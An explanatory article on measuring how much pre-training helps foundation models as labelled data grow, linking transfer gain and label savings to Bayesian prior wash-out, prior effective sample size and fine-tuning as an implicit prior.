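# Why pre-training helps less as labelled data grows, and what that means for testing foundation models

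## What does it mean to say that pre-training helps, and how is the help measured?

Pre-training means training a machine-learning model on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task its developers care about. It suits fields such as cardiology, where raw data are plentiful and expert labels are scarce. Archives hold millions of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but a team building software to detect a particular heart defect may have only a few hundred that a specialist has marked as showing the defect or not. The team can take a model that has already learned the general structure of heartbeats from an archive and train it further on the marked recordings. Detecting the defect is called the downstream task, and the specialist's marks are its labels.

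A foundation model is a pre-trained model that people can adapt to many downstream tasks. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a definition from researchers at Stanford, which adds that the pre-training generally relies on self-supervision. In self-supervision, the model learns from exercises made from the data themselves, such as filling in a masked stretch of a recording, so nobody has to write labels. According to *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026), the main reason researchers give for using such models is data efficiency, meaning that pre-training should cut the number of labelled examples a new task requires.

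To check whether pre-training helps, developers usually compare the pre-trained model with a scratch baseline, a model that learns from the downstream labels alone. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the network's outputs fit the labels. The scratch baseline starts from random weights, while the pre-trained model starts from the weights that pre-training produced. Developers commonly adapt the pre-trained model in one of two ways. In full fine-tuning, they continue to train all of its weights on the downstream labels. With a linear probe, they freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its outputs. A probe has far less to learn from the labels, but it cannot recover information that the task needs if the network's outputs omit it.

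In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp. They trained each network on the same labels from its pre-trained weights and again from random weights, keeping the architecture and output layer identical so that only the starting point differed. Other studies use a different baseline. Al-Masud and colleagues, for example, compared ECG foundation models with S4, a strong network of another design that they trained from scratch. That comparison is closer to what a hospital would want to know, but it does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the architecture also differs.

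### Learning curves and label budgets

Both models normally improve as labels accumulate. A plot of a model's score against its label budget n, the number of labelled examples available for the downstream task, is the model's learning curve. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, describe the curves of image classifiers with the formula

e(n) = α + ηn^γ

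Here e(n) is the error on test images after training on n examples, α is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, η sets the size of the error that labels can remove, and γ, a negative number, sets how quickly that removable error shrinks as n grows. Theory usually gives γ = −0.5, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the removable error. Hoiem and colleagues argue that the common practice of comparing models at a single training size misses a lot, because two classifiers with equal error at one size can differ at every other.

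A strict count of n includes the labels used for validation, the step in which developers choose settings such as the learning rate. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) counts this way in its low-label tests, which allow 32 or 128 labelled stretches of recording per class, including those used for validation. Chen and colleagues cut the training set to as little as 2% of its full size but kept the whole validation set, so a model trained at 2% also used validation labels that the percentage leaves out.

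### Three measures of the gap

The help from pre-training is the gap between the learning curves with and without it. One can measure this gap by fixing the number of labels and comparing losses, or by fixing a loss and comparing the numbers of labels needed to reach it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction for frozen networks in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, and warn that the ranking of two models at one number of labels can reverse at another.

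Transfer gain is the vertical distance on the plot, the pre-trained model's score minus the scratch baseline's score at the same label budget n. The horizontal distance is the number of labels saved, n̂ − n, where n̂ is the number of labels the scratch baseline needs to match the pre-trained model's score at n. Work on language models uses a closely related quantity called effective data transferred. The label multiplier is the ratio n̂/n.

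A result from particle physics can be expressed both as a transfer gain and as labels saved. *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors via self-supervised pre-training* (2026) reports scores as AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the task of telling neutrino types apart, with 1,000 labelled events, the scratch baseline scored 0.736 and the best pre-trained model 0.818, a transfer gain of 0.082. With 10,000 events, the scratch baseline still reached only 0.807. So n̂, the number of labels it needs to match the pre-trained model, is above 10,000, which means pre-training saved more than 9,000 labels and the multiplier is above ten. On a test for charm particles, also with 1,000 events, the gain was 0.045 and the scratch baseline needed about three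 times as many events to match the pre-trained model.

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, turned the horizontal reading into a standard measure, which they call utility:

U(n) = n̂/n − 1

If fine-tuning on 100 labels gives an accuracy that the scratch model reaches only with 500, then U(100) = 500/100 − 1 = 4, meaning that the scratch model needs four extra labels for every one used in fine-tuning. Utility is the label multiplier (here 5) minus one, and multiplying it by n gives the number of labels saved (here 400).

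Newell and Deng also sketch three ways in which a pair of learning curves can develop:

- The pre-trained model keeps a lasting lead. No number of labels brings the scratch model level, and utility is infinite.
- Both models end at the same ceiling, but the pre-trained model gets there with fewer labels.
- The curves merge while both models are still improving, before accuracy has reached any ceiling. From that point utility is zero.

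Transfer gain falls to zero when the pre-trained model and the model trained from scratch reach the same performance ceiling, and also when they converge early. With a shared ceiling, pre-training saves labels all the way up, and the gain disappears because neither model can improve further. With early convergence, pre-training stops helping while performance could still improve with more labels. Early convergence was the most common outcome in Newell and Deng's experiments, which used synthetic images.

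### Why the measures can disagree

The exchange rate between score and labels depends on how steep the scratch baseline's curve is. On a steep curve a few more labels make up a given deficit, while on a nearly flat one it can take thousands. Hoiem and colleagues summarise steepness in a quantity they call data-reliance, β, which for a curve with γ = −0.5 equals the error that more labels could still remove. By their formula, multiplying the labels by d lowers the error by (1 − 1/√d)β. Setting this equal to a transfer gain Δ and solving for d gives the label multiplier:

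d = 1/(1 − Δ/β)²

Suppose pre-training lowers the error by two percentage points. If the scratch baseline has ten points of removable error left, it would need 1.6 times as many labels to match that gain. If it has 2.5 points left, it would need 25 times as many. If it has two or fewer, it never catches up, and this is Newell and Deng's lasting lead.

In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026) pre-trained a network on signals from electrodes inside the brains of people watching films, then used a linear probe to decode what the viewers were hearing and seeing. Their baseline was the same kind of linear readout on the network's input features, so it was simpler than a network trained from scratch. With all labels in use, pre-training added 0.021 AUROC both when the probe was trained and tested on the same recording session and when it was trained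 on one person and tested on others. Although these gains were equal, the label savings differed widely. The pre-trained model matched the baseline's full-data score with 2.8 times fewer labels within a session and 21 times fewer across people (164 trials against 3,500).

The multiplier of 21 is so large because labels from one person are of limited use for decoding another. Across people, going from 164 trials to 3,500 raised the pre-trained model's score by only 0.021, and on a curve that flat, any small lead produces a large multiplier. The flat curve also makes the multiplier fragile. Its 95% interval runs from 8.4 to 64, and for one of the five test subjects the pre-trained model never reached the baseline's full-data score. The 164 trials also exclude the validation labels, which Tang and colleagues kept at full number throughout.

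Labels saved and the label multiplier can themselves move in opposite directions. Al-Masud and colleagues report a ratio that is the inverse of the label multiplier: the labels that a pre-trained model needs divided by the labels that S4 needs for the same score. For ECG-JEPA, one of their pre-trained models, on the task of predicting heart structure and function, the ratio was 0.11 where S4 had 250 labels and 0.40 where S4 had 2,000. In the smaller case ECG-JEPA needed about 28 labels, which saves some 220 and makes a multiplier of nine. In the larger case it needed about 800, which saves 1,200 and makes a multiplier of 2.5. Someone who looks at the multiplier will report that the help from pre-training faded, and someone who counts the labels saved will report that it grew more than fivefold. (The ratios come from fitted curves, so the value at the small end is the less certain one.)

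### A worked example

The disagreement affects how to interpret a shrinking lead. Suppose a model trained from scratch on n labels has an error rate of 2/√n, which is 20% with 100 labels and 2% with 10,000. Suppose also that pre-training helps model A as much as 400 extra labels would, whatever the value of n, so its error rate is 2/√(n + 400). For model B, pre-training always helps as much as having five times as many labels would, so its error rate is 2/√(5n).

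| Labels (n) | Scratch error | A: gain (points) | A: multiplier | A: labels saved | B: gain (points) | B: multiplier | B: labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 11.1 | 5 | 400 | 11.1 | 5 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 400 | 3.5 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 400 | 1.1 | 5 | 40,000 |

At 100 labels the two models are indistinguishable. At 10,000 labels model A has lost practically all of its advantage. Statisticians call this wash-out, the fading of a prior's influence as data accumulate. A prior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian gives to the hypotheses before seeing the task data. Model B keeps its relative advantage, making 55% fewer errors than the scratch baseline at every budget. Yet its transfer gain has also fallen, from 11.1 points to 1.1, because the baseline now makes so few errors that there is less to improve on.

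A shrinking transfer gain therefore does not by itself show wash-out. How fast it shrinks is more informative. Once n is large, model A's gain falls in proportion to n^(−3/2) and model B's in proportion to n^(−1/2), so ten times as many labels divide A's gain by about 32 and B's by about 3. This test relies on the scratch error following a clean power law, but real curves often flatten out above zero.

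Both patterns resemble published results, although the nearest examples concern techniques other than pre-training. Hoiem and colleagues found something like model B for data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly cropped and flipped versions of its images. On a collection of photographs of places, the error with n augmented images was roughly the error with 1.8n plain ones, at all the sizes they tried. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, found something closer to model A. They fine-tuned one pre-trained language model in two ways, with a generic output layer and with a prompt that phrased the task as a sentence with a blank to fill. They measured the area between the two learning curves over the range of accuracies that both reached, then divided it by the height of that range to get the average number of labels the prompt saved. The prompt saved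 about 3,500 labels on MNLI, a dataset of more than 390,000 examples that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Le Scao and Rush conclude that on large datasets prompts saved about as many labels but improved performance less.

To learn which pattern a given pre-trained model follows, one has to find n̂ at several budgets, which is possible only if the scratch baseline's curve reaches the pre-trained model's scores. Often it does not. Newell and Deng leave utility blank wherever the fine-tuned model beats every score of the scratch model. If the scratch model reaches its best accuracy at 100,000 labels, for instance, they cannot measure any utility above 1 at a budget of 50,000. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for numerical solvers of physical equations, had the same problem. On one of its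 two targets, with 10,000 fine-tuning samples, the scratch model's error never fell to the pre-trained model's in one of three random draws of the data, even with the full dataset of about 35,000 samples. The saving in that draw was too large to measure. The published figure averages only the other two draws, so it probably understates the saving.

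## Why should a prior matter less as data accumulate?

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect a lead to fade, as model A's did in the worked example. A Bayesian uses data to revise the prior, and the revised probabilities are called the posterior. Whether pre-training gives a model something like a prior is a separate question, but if it does, the theory of how priors fade applies to it, along with the exceptions.

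### Bayes' rule in logarithms

Call the unknown quantity θ and the observations x₁ to xₙ, and suppose that for any given θ the observations are independent of one another. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by its likelihood, the probability of the observations if that value is the true one. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(θ) + [log p(x₁ | θ) + … + log p(xₙ | θ)] + constant

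The constant is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The prior contributes a single fixed term, log p(θ), while the bracket gains a term with each observation. Dehaene (2019), in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, divides the whole expression by n. The bracket then becomes an average, which stabilises as n grows, while the prior term becomes log p(θ)/n and shrinks towards zero.

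A coin example shows how quickly data can outweigh a prior. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, but someone initially gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is fair rather than biased in this way. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.5 and each tail halves them, so an average toss adds about 0.19 to their base-2 logarithm. Bringing the odds to even means adding about 10, which takes about 53 tosses. The number of tosses grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds, so a prior of a million to one takes about 106 tosses and a billion to one about 158.

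### Estimating a Gaussian mean

For one textbook problem it is possible to work out exactly how much a prior helps. Measure an unknown quantity θ n times, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each measurement. Without a prior, the natural estimate is the average measurement x̄, whose expected squared error is σ²/n. Now add a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and variance τ². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

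−(θ − μ₀)²/(2τ²) − n(θ − x̄)²/(2σ²)

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is Gaussian too. Setting the derivative to zero gives its mean:

posterior mean = (n₀μ₀ + nx̄)/(n₀ + n), where n₀ = σ²/τ²

The prior therefore counts as n₀ extra measurements with an average of μ₀. The narrower the prior is compared with the noise, the larger n₀ is.

This estimate misses θ by [n₀(μ₀ − θ) + n(x̄ − θ)]/(n₀ + n). For a fixed θ, the average x̄ is right on average and has variance σ²/n, so the expected squared error is

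[n₀²(μ₀ − θ)² + nσ²]/(n₀ + n)²

If the prior is accurate, meaning that true values really do scatter around μ₀ with variance τ², then (μ₀ − θ)² averages σ²/n₀ and the whole expression reduces to σ²/(n + n₀). The gain over having no prior is

σ²/n − σ²/(n + n₀) = σ²n₀/[n(n + n₀)]

Once n is much larger than n₀, this is close to σ²n₀/n². The table uses σ² = 1 and n₀ = 10. Its last two columns are for a misleading prior, which is just as narrow but has its mean 1 away from the truth.

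| Measurements (n) | Error, no prior | Error, accurate prior | Gain | Error, misleading prior | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0.0009 | 0.0165 | −0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | 0.00108 | −0.00008 |

With the accurate prior, the gain shrinks by a factor of 55 from 10 to 100 measurements, and by another factor of 92 from 100 to 1,000. Model A's error of 2/√(n + 400) is the square root of the same formula, with σ = 2 and n₀ = 400. Because of the square root, its gain falls as n^(−3/2) instead of n^(−2).

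The misleading prior has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and its centre is 1 away from the true value, which is more than three standard deviations. The error after n measurements is (n + 100)/(n + 10)². With one measurement the prior helps, because a single noisy measurement is about as unreliable as the prior's wrong guess. With two or more it hurts. The error it adds peaks at about 0.28 with four measurements, then shrinks roughly as 80/n².

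In general, a prior of this kind lowers the error whenever

(μ₀ − θ)² < 2τ² + σ²/n

The right-hand side falls as n grows, so a prior that is somewhat off can help when there are few measurements and hurt when there are many. A prior whose mean is within 1.4 prior standard deviations of the truth helps at every n.

The harm from the misleading prior, like the gain from pre-training, looks different when counted in measurements. Ten measurements combined with this prior are as good as 3.6 without it, and a hundred are as good as about 60. As n grows, the loss approaches 80 measurements, even though the loss of accuracy shrinks to zero.

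### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Priors fade in the same way in a large class of other models. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows this for independent observations from a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The Gaussian's width shrinks as 1/√n. This limit doesn't depend on the prior, so two people who start from different priors end up with nearly the same posterior.

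*Bayes Procedures*, a chapter of van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998), gives conditions that amount to the following:

- The model is smooth at the true parameter value, and its Fisher information matrix there is invertible. In plain terms, a small step away from the truth in any direction changes the distribution of the data enough to be detectable.
- With enough data, a statistical test can separate the true value from all values more than a given distance away.
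- The prior has a density that is continuous and positive around the true value.

The third condition explains why the prior drops out. With n observations, the posterior concentrates around the truth in a window whose width is of order 1/√n. A continuous prior density is almost flat across a window that narrow, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate value there by nearly the same number, which cancels when the posterior is rescaled to add up to one.

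In the Gaussian example, the misleading prior shifts the estimate by 0.091 on average after 100 measurements, about as much as the posterior's standard deviation of 0.095. After 10,000 measurements, the shift is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The shift shrinks as 1/n but the standard deviation only as 1/√n, so the shift soon becomes small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

The prior fades even when the model is wrong. Dehaene explains that if no parameter value describes the data exactly, the posterior centres on the value whose distribution comes closest to the true one. People with different priors therefore come to agree on the best available approximation, which may be a poor one. Dehaene also points out a "trivial but worrying flaw" in theorems of this type, which is that they don't take the prior into account. They apply in the limit of endless data, so we can't use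 them to tell whether a strong prior has faded by the thousandth observation.

### When the prior does not wash out

If a prior gives the truth zero probability, no amount of data can correct it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no finite sum of likelihood terms can offset that. Suppose the prior for the coin that lands heads 75% of the time allows only values up to 60%. The posterior concentrates at 60% and stays 15 points off however many tosses follow, whereas the plain proportion of heads is typically closer after about ten tosses. By contrast, 158 tosses are enough to overcome a prior that puts the odds against the truth at a billion to one.

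When a model has infinitely many parameters, the posterior may converge to the wrong answer even if the prior puts positive probability around the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, contrast an ordinary die with one that has infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With the ordinary die, a Bayesian whose prior does not exclude the true probabilities will always find them as rolls accumulate. For the infinite die, Freedman constructed a prior in 1963 that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior converges with near certainty to a different distribution, so more rolls make the Bayesian more confident of the wrong answer.

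That prior was designed to fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually reply that nobody would use such a prior. They respond with an example that uses a prior of a kind practising Bayesians had proposed. To estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, they put a normal prior on the centre and a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, on the shape. For some true shapes with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate settles near one wrong value about half the time and near its mirror image the other half. The ordinary mean and median both find the right centre.

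The logarithmic argument breaks down here because, in the formula for the estimate, the prior on the shape contributes one factor for every observation, so its influence grows at the same rate as the likelihood's. But the same estimate does find the centre if the true distribution has a single, suitably regular peak, and for the infinite die some priors work whatever the true probabilities are.

Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, studies a model in which the data eventually outweigh the prior for any given parameter, but never for all of them at once. The model has infinitely many Gaussian means, each observed with noise variance 1/n, where n is the sample size. In one version, the prior variance of the i-th mean is 1/i², so each mean is a copy of the Gaussian example with a prior worth i² observations. At n = 10,000, the data outweigh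 the prior for about the first hundred means, and the prior outweighs the data for the rest. The boundary moves outwards in proportion to √n, but there are always means beyond it.

In this model the Bayesian estimate converges to the truth, and its total expected squared error is about 1.57/√n if the prior is accurate. Without a prior, each of the infinitely many means adds an error of 1/n, so the total is infinite and the gain from the prior never becomes small. In models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes Bayesian statements of uncertainty match how often they turn out right, but that agreement fails here.

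Freedman extends the warning to finite models with many parameters, where the data swamp the prior only when the sample is "large relative to the number of parameters". For example, in a linear regression with 1,000 coefficients and 100 observations, the coefficients can move in at least 900 independent directions without changing any fitted value. The likelihood is flat along those directions, so only the prior distinguishes one point from another.

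A variation that Freedman credits to the statistician Iain Johnstone has n means to estimate at sample size n, with prior variance and noise variance both equal to 1/n. The prior and the data therefore carry equal weight at every sample size, and the total expected error is always 1 without the prior and 0.5 with it. The errors stay constant partly by construction, since the prior gets narrower as n grows.

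*Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) describes the difficulty as finding a window around the true parameter values that is large enough to hold nearly all of the posterior but small enough for the prior to be almost flat inside it. Meeting both conditions gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

Singular models don't meet the theorem's first condition. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls a case regular if exactly one parameter value fits best and the expected loss has upward curvature in every direction around it, and singular otherwise. Models with layers or hidden variables are singular, and the loss of a trained deep network curves in far fewer directions than the network has weights. In singular models, a Gaussian does not approximate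 the posterior, however large the dataset.

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) gives the example of a mixture of two bell curves with three parameters: two means and a mixing weight. Suppose the data come from a single bell curve centred on zero. The mixture reproduces that curve if both means are zero, whatever the mixing weight, or if one curve is centred on zero and has all the weight, wherever the other is centred. More data cannot distinguish between these settings, so the prior continues to determine their relative probabilities. This does not affect predictions, because all the settings give the same ones.

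Singularity changes how quickly predictions improve. Watanabe's theory measures this with a number λ, the learning coefficient. After n observations, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) is lower than that of the data's probability under the true distribution by λ log n, apart from a smaller correction. The expected prediction error is the average amount this gap grows with one more observation. Since log(n + 1) − log n is close to 1/n, the error is about λ/n.

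In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, which is 3/2 for the mixture. When the data come from a single bell curve, λ is only 3/4. Drton and Plummer checked this by simulation, with 200 datasets at each of six sizes from 50 to 100. They plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the truth, against log n. The slope was −2.98 for data from two bell curves and −1.62 for data from one, compared with theoretical values of −3 and −1.5.

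For a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, λ depends only on the model and the truth, so the prior still drops out of the leading term of the prediction error. But if the prior density is zero at the singular points, λ can be larger, even above half the number of parameters. The ratio of the errors under two priors with different λ then does not approach one. If λ is twice as large under one prior, that prior needs twice as many observations to reach the same error, however large the sample, which is how model B behaved. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Watanabe's theory is inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples.

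### How many observations a prior is worth

In the Gaussian example, n₀ is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. Some other models also give this number directly. For a proportion with a beta(a, b) prior, seeing k successes in n trials gives a beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, so the prior counts as a + b trials.

*Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) gives a procedure for models where the effective sample size is less obvious. It starts with a second prior that has the same mean as the real one but a variance so large that it contains almost no information. The statistician updates this vague prior with m imaginary observations, for each m in a range, and measures how sharply the logarithm of each resulting posterior curves at the prior mean. The effective sample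 size is the m whose curvature is closest to the real prior's. For the Gaussian mean, the real prior has curvature 1/τ² and the updated vague prior has m/σ², which gives m = σ²/τ² again. The effective sample size depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so the same prior can have different effective sample sizes in different models.

Morita and colleagues recommend comparing the number of observations a prior is worth with the number in the dataset. For a dataset of 10 observations, a prior worth 1 is reasonable, while one worth 20 dominates the conclusions. Their main example is a cancer trial of two drugs in combination, planned for 60 patients, with a six-parameter model of how toxicity depends on the doses. The prior as a whole was worth 1.5 patients, but the parts describing each drug on its own were worth 547 and 757 patients, and the part describing their interaction was worth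 0.01. These figures made sense because doctors knew each drug well but had never combined them. In such a model, data from a few patients can outweigh the prior on one question, while data from the whole trial barely change the prior on another.

Methods for estimating how many observations a prior is worth can disagree. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) applied several to a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Two methods based on the prior's variance gave 33 observations, the method of Morita and colleagues gave 133, and a new method of their own gave 67. They propose choosing a method for which the expected effective sample size after N further observations equals the prior's plus N. Of the methods they compared, only their own meets this criterion.

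These numbers all measure how concentrated a prior is, not whether it is right, so the accurate and the misleading prior in the Gaussian example are both worth 10 observations. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014) also uses the observed data and allows negative values. Its measure of error adds the posterior variance to the squared error, which penalises a misplaced prior less than squared error alone. By its formula, the misleading prior is worth about −4 observations when there are 10 real ones and −22 when there are 100, compared with −6 and −40 by squared error alone.

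A prior that comes from earlier data raises a further problem, which Neuenschwander and colleagues describe for clinical trials that borrow control patients from past studies. The prior is worth fewer patients than the past studies contained, because trials differ from one another. For Gaussian measurements the size of the discount is easy to derive. Suppose M earlier measurements come from a source whose true mean differs from the present one by a random amount with variance ω². The prior variance is then σ²/M + ω², and the effective sample size is

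n₀ = σ²/(σ²/M + ω²)

However large M becomes, the M earlier measurements are never worth more than σ²/ω² new ones. With σ² = 1 and ω² = 0.1, ten earlier measurements are worth 5 new ones, a hundred are worth about 9, and a million are worth just under 10.

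## In what sense is a pre-trained network a prior?

Standard fine-tuning does not apply Bayes' rule, although developers often describe pre-trained weights as prior knowledge. In Bayes' rule, the prior adds a term to the log posterior, whereas in fine-tuning the pre-trained weights are only the starting point and do not appear in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) argue that using pre-trained weights only as a starting point is a very limited way to pass on what a network has learned. If training finds the minimum of the loss, they argue, the result should not depend on where it began, unless several minima fit the training data equally well. That exception matters a great deal for neural networks. ResNet-50, the image network in most of their experiments, has more than 23 million weights, so with only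 a thousand labels, a vast number of weight settings fit the labels perfectly.

### When a starting point acts like a prior

In the earlier regression with 1,000 coefficients and 100 observations, each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the 100 input vectors. The data leave 900 directions undetermined, so in those directions the coefficients keep their starting values however long training lasts. Training ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting point, so the starting point determines the coefficients in those directions, as a prior would. With more than 1,000 observations, there is normally one best setting of the coefficients, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

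Developers also tend to stop fine-tuning early, which keeps the weights closer to their initial values. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) call this an implicit bias towards the pre-trained model in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, though they found that some weights still moved far from those values.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extend the regression result to a simple network that can change its features. A diagonal linear network gives each input a hidden weight and an output weight, and the product of the two is that input's coefficient. (A second pair of weights, which the network subtracts, allows negative coefficients.) Anguita and colleagues pre-train the network on one task, reset the output weights, and fine-tune until the network fits the new labels exactly.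 They prove that, of all the coefficients that fit, fine-tuning selects the ones that minimise a certain penalty. For one limiting choice of initial weight sizes, the penalty is

Σ βᵢ²/|bᵢ|

where bᵢ is the coefficient of input i after pre-training and βᵢ is its coefficient after fine-tuning. A Gaussian prior would give the same penalty if its variance for each coefficient were proportional to |bᵢ|. The prior's mean is zero, not bᵢ, because the reset makes the network's output zero when fine-tuning begins. What carries over is which inputs mattered, and their coefficients can take either sign.

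Other initial sizes lead to other penalties, such as Σ|βᵢ|, which favours solutions that use few inputs, and Σβᵢ², which does not. Under both of these, pre-training does not affect the result. In an intermediate regime, fine-tuning partly reuses the pre-trained features and partly favours solutions with few inputs. This works best when the new task needs only some of the features from the old one. The two preferences trade off, so no choice of initial sizes gives both in full.

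Here a pre-trained network differs from a prior over functions. Two diagonal networks can compute the same function after pre-training, yet pre-training can strongly bias fine-tuning in one and have no effect on it in the other, because their weights had different sizes beforehand. A prior over functions would not depend on those sizes. In this model, the influence of pre-training also ends abruptly once there are as many labelled examples as coefficients. The labels have no noise, so only one set of coefficients then fits them, whatever the penalty.

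The formula for the network's error matched simulations, but it relies on a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general. Anguita and colleagues also tried different weight sizes in ResNet-18, a smaller image network. They pre-trained it on 98 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes of photographs and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. As in the theory, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved the fine-tuned network, and larger weights throughout made it worse. The ordering among the small sizes was not always consistent, and the tests did not control how many features the tasks shared.

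### Adding the prior to the loss

Fine-tuning takes a Bayesian form once the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. Li and colleagues add

(a/2)‖w − w⁰‖²

where w⁰ is the vector of pre-trained weights and a sets the strength of the penalty. If the rest of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, then the weights that minimise the total are the most probable ones under a Gaussian prior with mean w⁰ and variance 1/a. Statisticians call this a MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. The more usual penalty, weight decay, is (a/2)‖w‖². It corresponds to a prior with mean zero, so it pulls the network away from what it learned in pre-training. Li and colleagues tried several penalties that use w⁰ as the reference, and all of them did better than weight decay on image classification.

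Whether such a prior fades depends on whether the training loss sums or averages the errors. If it sums them over all n examples, the penalty stays fixed while the rest of the loss grows, as in Bayes' rule. But code often minimises the average error per example. Keeping the penalty weight a fixed then amounts to using a prior with variance 1/(na), which narrows with every new label and never fades, as in Johnstone's example. In practice, developers usually choose a separately for each dataset by checking accuracy on validation labels, so the downstream labels help to set the prior.

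The starting point matters even with the penalty. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Grachten and Chacón, who used the same penalty but began training from random weights, and concluded that the results were similar to those of learning from scratch. If the loss had a single minimum, training with the penalty would end at the same place from either starting point.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues build a more detailed prior. They continue training the pre-trained network on its original task and record its weights along the way. The average of these records becomes the mean of a Gaussian, and the way the weights vary around that average gives the covariance, which has a separate variance for each weight plus a few directions along which many weights vary together. The covariance is meant to identify which changes to the weights do little damage. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes,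 moving the weights along the main directions of variation raised the test loss much less than moving them in random directions.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then multiply the covariance by a factor s of at least 1. Pre-training on a very large dataset would make the Gaussian extremely narrow, but certainty about the best weights for the original task does not justify certainty about the best weights for a new one. The factor plays the same role as the variance between sources, ω², when statisticians borrow data from earlier studies. They choose s using held-out downstream labels, and find that setting it too small hurts much more than setting it too large.

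Finally, they use the widened Gaussian as the prior for the downstream task, with a separate zero-mean prior for the new output layer. They either search for the single most probable setting of the weights, which takes no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, or sample ten networks from the posterior and average their predictions. Sampling takes about five times as much training and ten times as much computation at test time.

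The table shows the percentage test error on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-50 after self-supervised pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. "Start only" means ordinary fine-tuning from the pre-trained weights. The last two columns come from a later replication, *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024).

| Labels | Start only | Prior, single network | Prior, averaged networks | Start only (Harvey) | Prior, single network (Harvey) |
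|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 84.3 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 50,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

In the original results, the prior helps most at 100 and 1,000 labels. The pattern is similar when the learned prior is compared with a zero-mean prior under the same averaging. The learned prior lowers error by 12 points at 10 labels, 25 at 100, 23 at 1,000, 4 at 10,000 and 0.4 at 50,000. The advantage is fairly small at first because a network learns little from ten photographs even with a good prior, and small at the end because the data outweigh the prior.

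Harvey and colleagues found much smaller gains, mainly because ordinary fine-tuning did far better in their experiments. With 1,000 labels its error was 19.1%, lower than the 21.6% that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported for their averaged networks. Harvey and colleagues corrected two problems in the original code, one of which scaled parts of the covariance inconsistently. They could not isolate the cause of the difference, but their best guess is that they tuned every method's settings separately at every label budget. By interpolation between the rows of the table, the prior helped a single network at 1,000 labels about as much as 800 extra labels in the original study and about 370 in the replication.

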